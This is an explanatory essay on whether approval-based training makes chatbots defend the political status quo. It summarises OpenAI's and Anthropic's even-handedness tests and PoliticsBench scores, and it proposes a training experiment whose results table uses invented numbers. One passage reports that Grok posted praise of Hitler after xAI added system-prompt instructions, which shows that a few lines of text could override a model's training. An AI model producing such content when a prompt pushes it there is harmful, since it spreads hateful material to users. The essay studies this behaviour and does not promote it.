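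The order can't have started the habit, since OpenAI was telling raters how to handle "culture war" topics three years earlier. Companies have since begun to measure the result. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an OpenAI test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. A grading model marks ChatGPT's answers down if they state political opinions as ChatGPT's own, cover only one side, dismiss the user's view, inflame it or refuse without good reason. Under these rules, "Inheritance is unfair" loses marks as a personal opinion even if every rater would have liked it.

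Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts that request the same task from opposing political positions. Anthropic scored its own models at 94 and 95 per cent for even-handedness. It also said it uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of written traits. One of these traits is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

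In this kind of training, a model replaces the human rater and judges answers against a written trait. The training still rewards some answers over others, but the reward no longer depends on what people happen to like. So even if chatbots do defend the status quo, human approval may not be the cause.

A rule about balance could produce that behaviour on its own. Both companies' tests compare how a chatbot treats left and right, or opposing sides, so it could do well without ever mentioning abolishing inheritance. But a rule that forbids personal opinions also forbids the chatbot to call the present law fair.

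xAI has had different aims for Grok. Khetan and Khetan quote a system prompt that allows Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and seek a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. That sounds much like the other companies' policies, but in July 2025 xAI also encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims if it could support them. The same month, Grok published posts on X praising Hitler. xAI blamed instructions added outside the underlying model, and removed them. Whatever raters had taught Grok, a few lines of text were enough to override it.

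In *PoliticsBench*, Grok scored −8 and the other seven models scored between 25 and 39. Grok's answers varied so much between scenarios that its average can't be distinguished from zero. But a deliberately balanced answer scored 15.5, not zero, when Khetan and Khetan gave it to their judges, so Grok was about as far to the right of balance as Meta's Llama was to the left. All the major companies use approval-based training, so it can't by itself explain a difference like this. It could still explain what their chatbots have in common, and despite its differences from the rest, Grok still rejected almost every Swiss referendum.

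### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test this by training the same base model with and without approval data. The base model should have learned only from text written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because later web pages contain a lot of chatbot writing. For the same reason, people would have to write the example answers without a chatbot's help. Otherwise, the version trained without approval data could still have learned the effects of approval training from other companies' models.

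The researchers would start with one model trained on these examples and make three more versions of it. All three would learn from the same pairs of answers, and many of the pairs would set a balanced answer against a committed one, unlike Bhatia and colleagues' comparisons. For the first version, the winner of each pair would be picked at random. For the second, raters would choose whichever answer they preferred. For the third, the same raters would follow a written rule that rewards balance.

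Each version would then assess a few hundred disputed arrangements, once as existing law and once as a proposal, and blind judges would rate how fair each answer made the arrangement look, from 1 to 9. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| How the winners were chosen | Rating as existing law | Rating as a proposal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.6 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| By raters' own preferences | 6.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
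| By raters following a rule | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.1 |

Here the model already slightly favoured existing law before any training on approval (first row). Raters' preferences added 0.6 to the gap, so approval-based training would be a cause. The rule removed most of the gap, so a company that enforced it would have a fairer chatbot than one that let its raters choose freely. If all three gaps were 0.4, the cause would be the pretraining text or the example answers, and testing the base model would help to show which. If only the third row had a large gap, the cause would be the company's rule.

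The researchers would also need to repeat the training many times. In the most erratic row of Itzhak and colleagues' results, the standard deviation between runs was 0.44. If *n* is the number of runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

0.44 × √(2/n)

With three runs it is 0.36, so a real difference of 0.2 on their scale would not be detectable. Reducing the 0.36 to 0.1 would take about 39 runs of each version. In the rows with the least variation, the standard deviation was about 0.03, and three runs would be more than enough. A small trial would show whether three runs are enough or many more are needed. With small open models, a university could afford even 39 runs of each version.

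The raters' country would also matter. Norway has a wealth tax and Sweden does not, so a model trained on Norwegians' choices might defend the tax in every country, while one trained on Swedes' choices might oppose it everywhere. Each would defend the status quo at home, but only because it had learned a local opinion. Raters' approval would have taught the models to favour whatever already exists only if both defended the tax in Norway and opposed it in Sweden.
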